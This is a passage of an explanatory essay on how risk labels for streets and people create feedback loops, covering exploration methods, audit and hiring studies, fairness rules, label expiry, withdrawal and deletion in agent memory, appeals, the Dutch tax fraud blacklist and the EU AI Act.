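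Reported incidents need no such filter. But the method assumes that patrols discover crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much there is. It also wastes data, throwing away 82 of 100 genuine discoveries in the first row of the table. With many districts, the system would have to keep discovered incidents in inverse proportion to each district's chance of a patrol, so if one district got 100 times as many patrols as another, the system could keep at most 1% of the incidents found in the more patrolled district.

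### Weighting by the chance of a visit

A system that accepts weights can keep every incident and weight each one by 1/p, where p is the probability that a patrol would go to the place where it occurred. In the first row of the table, North's 90 incidents count as 90/0.9 = 100, and South's ten count as 10/0.1 = 100. This works because a place with incident rate a contributes p × a × 1/p = a on average. Survey statisticians call this method the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and Ensign and colleagues describe their repair as a variant of it.

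Visit counts are usually enough to estimate the rate on a single street. Weights are more useful when a fleet combines many places into one estimate or trains a model on them. Suppose a tenth of a city's streets have an incident rate of 20% and the rest have a rate of 5%, but 900 of the fleet's 1,000 trips go to the riskier tenth. The fleet will see about 185 incidents, a rate of 18.5%. Weighting each trip by how rarely the fleet visits that kind of street brings the estimate down to the true average of 6.5%.

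However, weights can make an estimate very unstable. If the fleet has a 1% chance of visiting a street on any day, each incident it records there counts as 100. If the street actually has incidents on 5% of days, an estimate based on 100 days will be zero about 95% of the time, and most of the other estimates will be 100%, even though the estimates average 5%.

If the fleet never visits a street, p is zero and the method fails, because there are no incidents to weight and 1/0 has no value. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which a decision-maker learns the outcome only for the cases it selects. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only under strict overlap, which means that every kind of case has a chance of selection safely above zero, and only if the choice depended on nothing missing from the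 record. If a judge saw something that the data leave out, its method can give only a range of possible answers.

Another approach is to have a model predict the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) does this because comparing groups only among the people a system has accepted can be misleading. For a closed street, though, the model would have to predict from other streets, and that kind of guess can lead a fleet to avoid every street of tower blocks.

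### Test visits

A fleet can keep p above zero by sending a small share of its trips to places it would otherwise avoid. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026), which discusses AI systems that filter their own possible actions, warns that random selection must include rejected options as well as approved ones. The rejected options must be chosen at a known rate that does not depend on the system's own scores. Otherwise the system could stop testing the places it is most wrongly confident about.

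Suppose the fleet is testing whether 5% or 20% of visits to Mill Street end in an incident. Each uneventful visit multiplies the odds in favour of 5% by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. Twenty in a row multiply them by 1.19^20, or about 31. If the fleet initially assigned an 80% probability to the higher rate, it would then assign about 89% to the lower one. A fleet that makes 100 trips a day and sends one in 100 to Mill Street would need 20 days to make these visits.

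A street with a 5% incident rate has only a 36% chance of 20 uneventful visits, so the fleet should not require a record without incidents. Each incident divides the odds in favour of the lower rate by four, and it takes about eight uneventful visits to offset that. With one incident in 20 visits, the evidence still favours the lower rate by 6.5 to 1. With two, it is close to even and the fleet needs more visits.

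Sharing results makes these tests much faster and leads to far fewer incidents. A single robot that made one trip a day, and used one trip in 100 to test Mill Street, would take 2,000 days to make 20 visits. If 100 robots each made their own 20 visits to a street with a 20% rate, their 2,000 visits would lead to about 400 incidents, compared with about four if they shared the results of 20 visits. But the fleet's test visits have to cover every labelled street. If the 100 robots had labelled 50 streets and used one trip in 100 for tests, they would visit each street once every 50 days and take almost three years to make 20 visits to each.

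### Letting the evidence set the test rate

A fixed test rate applies equally to a street with one bad visit and a street with 50. Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s, adjusts the rate to the evidence. For each street, the software keeps a range of plausible incident rates, with more weight on the more likely ones. Before each trip, it draws one rate at random from each street's range and picks the street with the lowest draw.

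Suppose a robot can take either of two streets. The fleet has visited one 100 times and had five incidents. It has visited the other once and had an incident. If the software started out treating all incident rates as equally plausible, it would choose the second street on about one trip in 250. An uneventful visit there would raise that to about one trip in 90, while a second incident would lower it to about one in 3,250. The software therefore never rules the street out, but it tests it less and less as incidents accumulate.

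Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), the algorithm that outperformed language models at choosing between two peers, instead adds a bonus to options the agent has rarely tried. This can cause trouble in a fleet, because if 100 robots read the same scores before any results come back, UCB will send them all to the same rarely visited street. Thompson sampling would spread them out, because each robot makes its own random draw.

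Thompson sampling is designed to make good choices, so it can leave some risks poorly measured. When Revelas and colleagues used it to pick which simulated insurance claims to investigate, it soon learned which types were often fraudulent, but its estimates for the low-risk types remained uncertain because it rarely picked them. A fleet that avoids danger would instead measure the dangerous streets poorly, because it would rarely visit them. That is acceptable for planning routes, but less so for telling residents how risky their street is.

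### Tests on insurance claims and tax audits

Revelas and colleagues also simulated the usual practice of investigating the claim with the highest predicted risk. The insurer investigated the same type of claim 1,000 times, so it could learn how often claims of that type were fraudulent, but not how much each of two characteristics contributed. Its estimates settled on wrong values. When the insurer picked claims at random, with a higher chance for those that looked more suspicious, its estimates approached the true values. The researchers have not proved that this always works.

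Tax data provide a more realistic test. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, audits about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to declare. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) used these audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate how different methods would choose returns. Each method could choose 600 returns a year out of more than 10,000. The IRS had audited all of them, so the researchers also knew what a method would have found in the returns it didn't choose.

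In the table, bias is the average error in the estimate of what all taxpayers owed, and spread is how much that error varied between runs.

| How the method chose returns | Undeclared tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amount | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| UCB | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
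| Highest predicted amount, with a tenth at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| At random within risk groups, with weights | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

The last four methods found similar amounts of tax, with differences within the margin of error. The method with no deliberate exploration did at least as well as the others, perhaps because tax returns vary so much that it came across new types anyway. Its estimate for taxpayers as a whole was badly biased, but choosing a tenth of the returns at random cut the bias by more than half. UCB hardly reduced the bias, and it selected more people with very high incomes for audit, whose returns are hard to predict, without finding more tax.

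Henderson and colleagues prefer the weighted method because government agencies often need unbiased estimates. Its bias is 0.4%, but its typical error in a single year, which combines bias and spread, is about 31%, compared with 19% for the method without exploration and 10% for the method with a random tenth. A delivery company, which has no legal duty to avoid bias, would probably do better with the random tenth.

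### Hiring as exploration

A company that interviews only the kinds of people it has hired before has the same problem as a fleet that avoids a labelled street. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compares two ways of choosing whom to interview, using 88,666 job applications to a large American company. A standard algorithm picked the applicants most likely to be hired, based on past interviews. A UCB algorithm added a bonus for applicants whose education, work history or other characteristics were rare in the data.

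| Who chose the applicants | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Estimated share hired after an interview |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| UCB algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

The UCB algorithm more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected, and its choices were much more likely to be hired than the recruiters' choices. It may have led to slightly fewer successful hires than the standard algorithm. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure.

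The algorithms never chose anyone in practice, so Li and colleagues used inverse-probability weights to estimate the results for applicants whom the recruiters had not interviewed. They checked that the recruiters had some real chance of picking each kind of applicant that the algorithms would have chosen. They also used the random assignment of applicants to strict and lenient recruiters to look for signs that recruiters relied on hidden information, and found none.

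The study provides less evidence that exploration corrects false beliefs. In 16 months of real data, neither algorithm showed signs of learning. Li and colleagues therefore ran a simulation in which the quality of Black applicants rose steadily, and the UCB algorithm detected the change much sooner than the standard one. In simulations where the quality of a group's applicants fell, the UCB algorithm selected fewer of them once it had detected the decline, which a fixed quota would not do.

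Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, ran a live test, hiring 952 randomly chosen workers in an online marketplace and posting public evaluations of their work. Being hired improved their later chances of employment, and so did a more detailed evaluation. Under plausible assumptions, the benefits to the whole market exceeded the cost. But an employer who pays for such a trial shares the benefit with every competitor who reads the evaluation, so employers hire too few untested people. Ten shops that share a blacklist have the same problem, since each would rather another shop risked letting a listed customer in. A company that owns all its robots avoids it, because the company gets the full benefit of the test visits it pays for.

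### Who bears the cost of a test

Some random checks will fall on people who have done nothing wrong. In the tax data, more than half of the fully random audits found almost nothing. Henderson and colleagues note that taxpayers can see such audits as unfair and that the audits may harm later compliance. Choosing only a tenth at random raised the share of fruitless audits from 36.5% to 38.3%, or about 11 more a year out of 600. This much smaller burden is a reason to prefer a small random share to Harcourt's proposal of choosing everyone at random, at least when the purpose is to learn. A robot that drives down a street burdens the residents even less, provided that it treats them normally.

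Danger is a harder limit on test visits. Twenty visits to a street with a 20% incident rate will lead to about four incidents, which a company can accept if they are jammed wheels. It can also send an empty robot or start in daylight, although the results will then be weaker evidence about loaded robots at night. Test visits are nearly useless for measuring rare but severe harm. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one visit in 1,000 ends in a shooting would take about 3,000 visits without one, or more than eight years at one a day. A fleet has to rely on reports from residents, hospitals and the police for these risks.

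### Fairness rules and accuracy

Some designers limit the harm by restricting how unequal the patrols may be. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* describes a crime model that is penalised when a group's share of patrols departs from its share of the population. The penalty brought patrols into line with population, but the forecasts became less accurate and the patrols could prevent less crime. Such a rule would also weaken the feedback loop, since no group's neighbourhoods could receive all the patrols. It would not show whether a label was true, because the patrols would be divided by population either way.

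*Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (2018) uses a different standard, under which offenders should have the same chance of being caught in every district. This is close to Harcourt's principle. To apply the standard, a police force needs to know how much crime its patrols miss in each district, so it would still need test visits or some other independent source.

Fairness rules for pretrial detention can increase violent crime and lead to the jailing of relatively low-risk people. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) used data from Broward County, Florida, to compare rules that detain 30% of defendants before trial. Requiring equal detention rates for each racial group raised estimated violent crime by 9%, and 17% of the people detained were relatively low-risk. Requiring equal rates of wrongful detention instead raised estimated violent crime by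 7%, and 14% of the people detained were relatively low-risk.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reply that such calculations rely on a faulty measure. They studied data from COMPAS, a widely used program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The data record who was arrested again, which depends on policing as well as behaviour. They found racial bias in the data, and more in the predictions of common models trained on that data. A fairness rule that makes a model worse at predicting arrests could therefore make it better at predicting crimes.

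This is a good reason to distrust the 9% figure, but it doesn't show that the true loss of accuracy is zero. As Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge, no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. Without data on who commits crimes, nobody can measure exactly how much a fairness rule lowers or raises accuracy.

### When the outcome itself is wrong

The same gap limits every method in this section. Suppose a company's software makes its cameras more sensitive on streets with a risk label. Mill Street, which has the label, and an unlabelled street both have a true attempted-theft rate of 5%, but on Mill Street the cameras also record a harmless approach as an attempted theft on three visits in 100, so the recorded rate there is 8%. After 10,000 visits, the fleet's confidence interval for Mill Street would be about 7.5% to 8.5%, which excludes the true rate. Visit counts,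 weights and random tests would all support the wrong figure.

The hiring study has a version of this problem, because it judges applicants by whether the company's managers chose to hire them. If the managers were prejudiced, even an algorithm that explored widely would learn their prejudice. Li and colleagues accept this, and describe their results as a test of whether algorithms can improve decisions by the company's own standards.

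The delivery company could do more, since it controls how its robots record events. It could use the same camera settings on every street and count only things that are hard to misread, such as a broken sensor or a missing parcel. For everything else, it could ask people to review a random sample of recordings, including uneventful ones, without telling them which streets have a label.

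## Correcting the record with expiry dates, source tracking, appeals and deletion

Suppose someone reviews the recording from Mill Street and finds that robot 17's sensor wore out. The company knows its "unsafe" label was a mistake. But the label is still in the store, along with the summaries and rules that people and software have derived from it, so deleting the label alone won't be enough.

### Warnings that fade with age

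A company can limit the damage from mistakes it never finds by letting every warning fade. If a label starts with strength w₀ and has a half-life of h days, its strength after t days is

w = w₀ × (1/2)^(t/h)

If a label has a half-life of 30 days, a quarter of its strength remains after 60 days and an eighth after 90. If robots avoid a street until its label falls to a quarter of its starting strength, they avoid it for two half-lives, or 60 days.

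Ants use a similar system when they mark paths to food with pheromones, scents that evaporate unless other ants renew them. In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Marco Dorigo and colleagues built this into software that searches for short routes. Simulated ants leave a number on each stretch they use, and in every round the software multiplies that number by 1 − ρ before adding new deposits. If ρ is 10%, an old deposit loses half its strength in about 6.6 rounds. Engineers later used such digital pheromones to guide groups of drones, attracting them to targets and repelling them from threats.

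Evaporation suits food trails because ants keep renewing the useful ones. But a warning keeps robots away, so none of them renews it even if the danger remains, and true warnings fade as fast as false ones.

The table shows the resulting trade-off for a hypothetical fleet that makes five trips a day on each open street and closes a street for a fixed time after any accident. The fleet has an accident on one trip in 500 on an ordinary street and one trip in 50 on a dangerous street.

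| Length of the ban | Share of the time an ordinary street is open | Accidents a year on a dangerous street |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 100% | 37 |
| 7 days | 93% | 21 |
| 30 days | 77% | 9 |
| 180 days | 36% | 2 |
| Permanent | 0% in the long run | One, then none |

The company can do better by doubling the ban each time, from 7 days to 14, 28 and so on, and resetting it to 7 days once a street has been open for 30 days without an accident. A dangerous street would then have about six accidents in the first year instead of 21. A dangerous street would go 30 open days without an accident only about one time in 20, compared with three times in four for an ordinary street, so the long bans would fall mainly on dangerous streets.

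The half-life should match how long the danger usually lasts, as the lifetimes on Coco's sidewalk map do. When a label expires, the street should go back to "unobserved", because nobody has shown that it is safe. The label's age should count from the original observation, or every new copy of a report would extend the ban.

Ding and colleagues found that software for agents mostly "forgets" old entries by giving them less weight rather than deleting them, so the right search can still find them.

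### Withdrawing one false report

Suppose robot 17's report led to the label on Mill Street, the label went into a weekly summary of the district, and a language model used the summary to write a rule that streets with tower blocks are risky. If every entry lists the entries its writer used, the company can withdraw the report in five steps.

1. An engineer marks robot 17's report as false.
2. The software follows the links forward and finds the label, the summary and the rule.
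3. It takes all three out of use at once, before anyone starts repairs.
4. It rebuilds whatever the remaining evidence supports, such as a summary of the district's other reports.
5. It tests each new version and puts it into use only if it passes and any repaired entries it relies on have passed too.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure of this kind on the stored memories of language-model agents. In six existing memory systems, 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected entries stayed in use after a source was deleted, corrected or became outdated, and more than 92% of later actions relied on invalid information. Both figures fell to zero with the new procedure. This follows from its design, because it withdraws everything it can trace and the test gave it every link.

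After a deletion, the system produced valid replacements for only 22.4% of the withdrawn entries it might have repaired in one set of tasks and 5.1% in another. Attempting every possible repair would have raised these figures to just 24.6% and 5.5%.

The procedure also needs nearly complete records. With 1% of the links missing, 17.7% of the affected entries stayed in use, and with 5% missing, 61.8% did. These figures are close to those expected if a typical entry were 20 links from its source, since the chance of at least one missing link in 20 is 18% at the 1% rate and 64% at the 5% rate.

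Margalit and colleagues tested whether a memory service could trace entries back to their source, but a withdrawal requires tracing in the other direction, from the source to everything derived from it. The service retired a contradicted entry in only 98 of 200 trials because its duplicate filter also blocked some corrections. Margalit and colleagues suggest checking for contradictions before duplicates. Even then, retiring the label on Mill Street would not correct the district summary. Ding and colleagues note that after updating a fact, systems rarely re-examine what they derived from it.

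### Deleting what nobody can find

A language model may not record which earlier entries influenced a summary. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) therefore count everything in the model's input as a source, and encrypt each entry with a key calculated from the keys of its sources. Destroying the key to robot 17's report would make everything derived from that report unreadable, including encrypted copies in old backups, without anyone having to find those copies first.

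Ameur and colleagues planted secrets in conversations, had a language model write memories of them, and then deleted the original messages. An attacker with all the files and the current keys could recover 70 of the 71 secrets after ordinary deletion, and 67 when each entry had its own key. With linked keys, the attacker recovered none.

Deleting every summary that drew on a withdrawn report also removes a lot of sound material. Suppose the company withdraws 1% of its reports at random. A summary written from 100 reports has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of surviving, while one written from four reports has a 96% chance. In the experiment, forgetting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it worked from four turns at a time. Answers based on the shorter notes were also better, so writing from small batches seems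 worthwhile even if the company rarely deletes anything. The company can rewrite lost summaries from the surviving reports, but it has to run the model again to do so.

Linked keys have no effect on a readable copy that has left the system. If an insurer has already bought the warning about Mill Street, the company has to ask the insurer to remove it. If the insurer's version then comes back as a report, the store will treat it as a new source.

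Few systems offer anything like this protection. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues reviewed, 66 dealt with forgetting and 27 with undoing the effects of a bad entry. None gave a method for deleting an entry from every dependent summary, index and later action and proving that nothing remained. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) found that agents could still reconstruct deleted information exactly from material derived from it. *GateMem* (2026), which tests deletion and access rules in memory shared by several parties, describes current designs as brittle.

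Deleting a label also doesn't undo what people did because of it. If the Belastingdienst refused a family a payment plan because of an entry in its fraud list, the family needs compensation, and a record of the refusal helps prove the claim. Tamper-proof logs preserve such records but make deletion impossible. The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, suggests a compromise in *Advies omgaan met signalen en meldingen over vermoedens van niet-naleving* (2026), its advice to the Belastingdienst on handling reports of suspected tax violations. Once a case is closed, the Belastingdienst may have to keep the file under archive law, but only the staff who manage the archive should be able to open it.

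### Labels inside model weights

A label in a store, such as the warning about Mill Street, occupies one entry. If a company trains a model on that label, no single parameter, or weight, holds it, because the training slightly changes many weights, and each weight also reflects thousands of other examples.

Zhao and colleagues measured the difference on a language-model add-on trained on records of tool use. Suppression is the share of withdrawn material that no longer affected the add-on's output.

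| Repair | Suppression in the weights | Later actions that used invalid information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 100% |
| Stored entries only | 12.5% | 0% |
| Weights only | 85.7% | 83.4% |
| Both | 86.4% | 0% |

Neither repair could replace the other, and using both still left about 14% of the withdrawn material in the weights. Retraining the add-on without that material raised suppression to 91.8% but took 8.4 times as much computation as the method in the table.

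Ding and colleagues describe further problems with removing information from a model's weights. Rewording a question can bring back something the model had supposedly forgotten, and a dishonest provider can pass a deletion check while keeping the data. A fleet can avoid much of this by having its robots look up street labels in the store instead of training a model on them. The fleet would then lose the ability to predict labels for new streets, but such predictions can also spread a wrong label to every street of tower blocks.

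### What an appeal needs

A resident may know something no robot recorded, such as that robot 17 had scraped against scaffolding a street away. She can use that knowledge only if she knows the label exists. A useful notice would state what the label covers, when it expires, who can read it and which decisions depend on it.

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an organisation that gets personal data from someone else normally has to inform the person within a month. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepts that the tax authority may delay if telling the person would wreck an investigation, but says it must at least explain publicly that it collects such reports. In January 2026, the tax authority's privacy statement still did not mention them.

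The notice also has to give reasons that someone can answer. "Unsafe" is too vague, but a resident can respond to "one broken sensor at 23:40 on 3 March, in 150 visits". The company can protect an informant's name and still disclose the kind of source it relied on, but it can't give reasons it never recorded. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Belastingdienst had written to about 200,000 people on its fraud list by April 2022, but only about half of them had learned why they were on it. The Belastingdienst said it would tell people if it did not know the reason.

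Finally, the notice should name a person or office with the power to change the entry. A shop assistant who receives a Facewatch alert can't correct the watchlist. The decision-maker should not be the person who wrote the label, and should have a deadline. Under the GDPR, people can ask an organisation to restrict its use of disputed data while it checks their accuracy. If it corrects or deletes the data, it normally has to tell everyone it shared the data with.

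The right correction depends on where the mistake happened. New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner gives the example of a shop that uses facial recognition to look for customers who have been violent. If the shop put the wrong person on its watchlist, it has to delete that person's biometric data from the list. If the system wrongly matched an innocent customer to someone who belongs on the list, she has no entry to delete. The shop might instead add a note about the false match, replace a poor photograph, or require a closer match before the system raises an alert.

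Appeals can introduce their own bias. Residents with time, confidence and access to a lawyer will probably appeal more often, so false labels on their streets will disappear first. Crime reports in Bogotá were similarly uneven. The company can reduce this bias by treating a successful appeal as evidence about the rule behind the label. If one accident didn't justify Mill Street's label, the company should recheck every street it labelled after one accident.

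### What Dutch law required of the fraud list

The fine for the Dutch fraud list shows how data protection principles apply to risk labels. The European Data Protection Board describes the fine in *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'* (2022), a notice on its website.

| Principle | What the tax authority did wrong | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Kept the list without a legal basis | €1,000,000 |
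| Purpose | Did not specify in advance what the list was for | €750,000 |
| Accuracy | Held incorrect and outdated entries | €750,000 |
| Storage limits | Kept entries too long | €250,000 |

The other €950,000 was for poor security and late consultation of the authority's privacy officer. The regulator reduced the storage fine from €750,000 because that violation overlapped with the lack of a legal basis.

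In its 2026 advice, the regulator recommends that one central office assess each report when it arrives, delete the plainly unreliable ones, and record which department gets the rest and what it does with them. Staff should also remove irrelevant details, such as a tipster's remark that his neighbour is Asian. If a check finds no violation, they should delete the report unless they have a good reason to keep it, in which case they must note that they found nothing wrong. Staff often failed to add such notes to the old list.

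The advice also warns against turning one report into a label for a group. An internal report about false gift deductions through one Ghanaian institution had led officials to scan every childcare benefit applicant with Ghanaian nationality. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says authorities must justify such selection criteria beforehand, for example with validated statistics. Source tracking would help here too by connecting the scan to the single report behind it.

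Closing the list led the tax authority to almost stop using fraud reports. By October 2022, more than 25,000 reports from citizens and companies lay untouched, according to NL Times' *Over 25,000 fraud cases on the shelf at Dutch tax office*. If roughly nine out of ten tips were untrue, as one employee thought, about 2,500 of these reports were true. The authority's regular checks and special fraud teams may still have caught some of those cases.

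The authority had designed a temporary replacement, but the regulator advised against using it because the risk assessment covered how staff would record reports but not how they would use them. By January 2026, the authority had resumed work on five of the roughly 40 types of report it wanted to use again, all from public bodies, such as prosecutors reporting seized cash. Bringing the reports back gradually seems sensible, but almost six years is a long time to be without most of them. An organisation that builds deletion and appeals into a list from the start is less likely to have to choose between keeping a harmful list and having none.

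### Why places have nobody to appeal for them

Data protection law gives rights to identifiable people, so it may not cover a risk score for Mill Street as a whole. If a resident asks what data the company holds about her, the company may truthfully answer that it only has data about the street. She may not even be a customer. If the company adds the street's score to her account and uses it to refuse her order, the score arguably becomes data about her. The harm is also spread across hundreds of households, each with little reason to spend days on a complaint.

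A company could voluntarily publish its labels for places, with reasons and end dates, and let any resident, shopkeeper or local council appeal them. Residents of Rio could not challenge Waze's secret list. But a public map of "unsafe" streets could also spread the stigma among people who had never heard of the label, such as house buyers. Telling the council about the labels and answering residents who ask about their own street would probably do less harm.

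The EU's AI Act does little to fill the gap. Article 5, adopted in 2024 and in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits. It doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. A list like Chicago's would come close to the ban, but because it used arrest records, it's arguable whether it was based "solely" on profiling. When police use systems that combine profiling with other evidence to assess people, the Act regulates them as high-risk instead of banning them.

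The ban in Article 5 concerns predictions about people, so it doesn't normally apply to labels on places. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban confirm that, in principle, it doesn't cover forecasts of where crime will happen. PredPol's map squares and the label on Mill Street would therefore remain legal under this article. The ban could apply if police software used the street's label to make a prediction about a resident, for example by scoring her as a likely offender because of her address.
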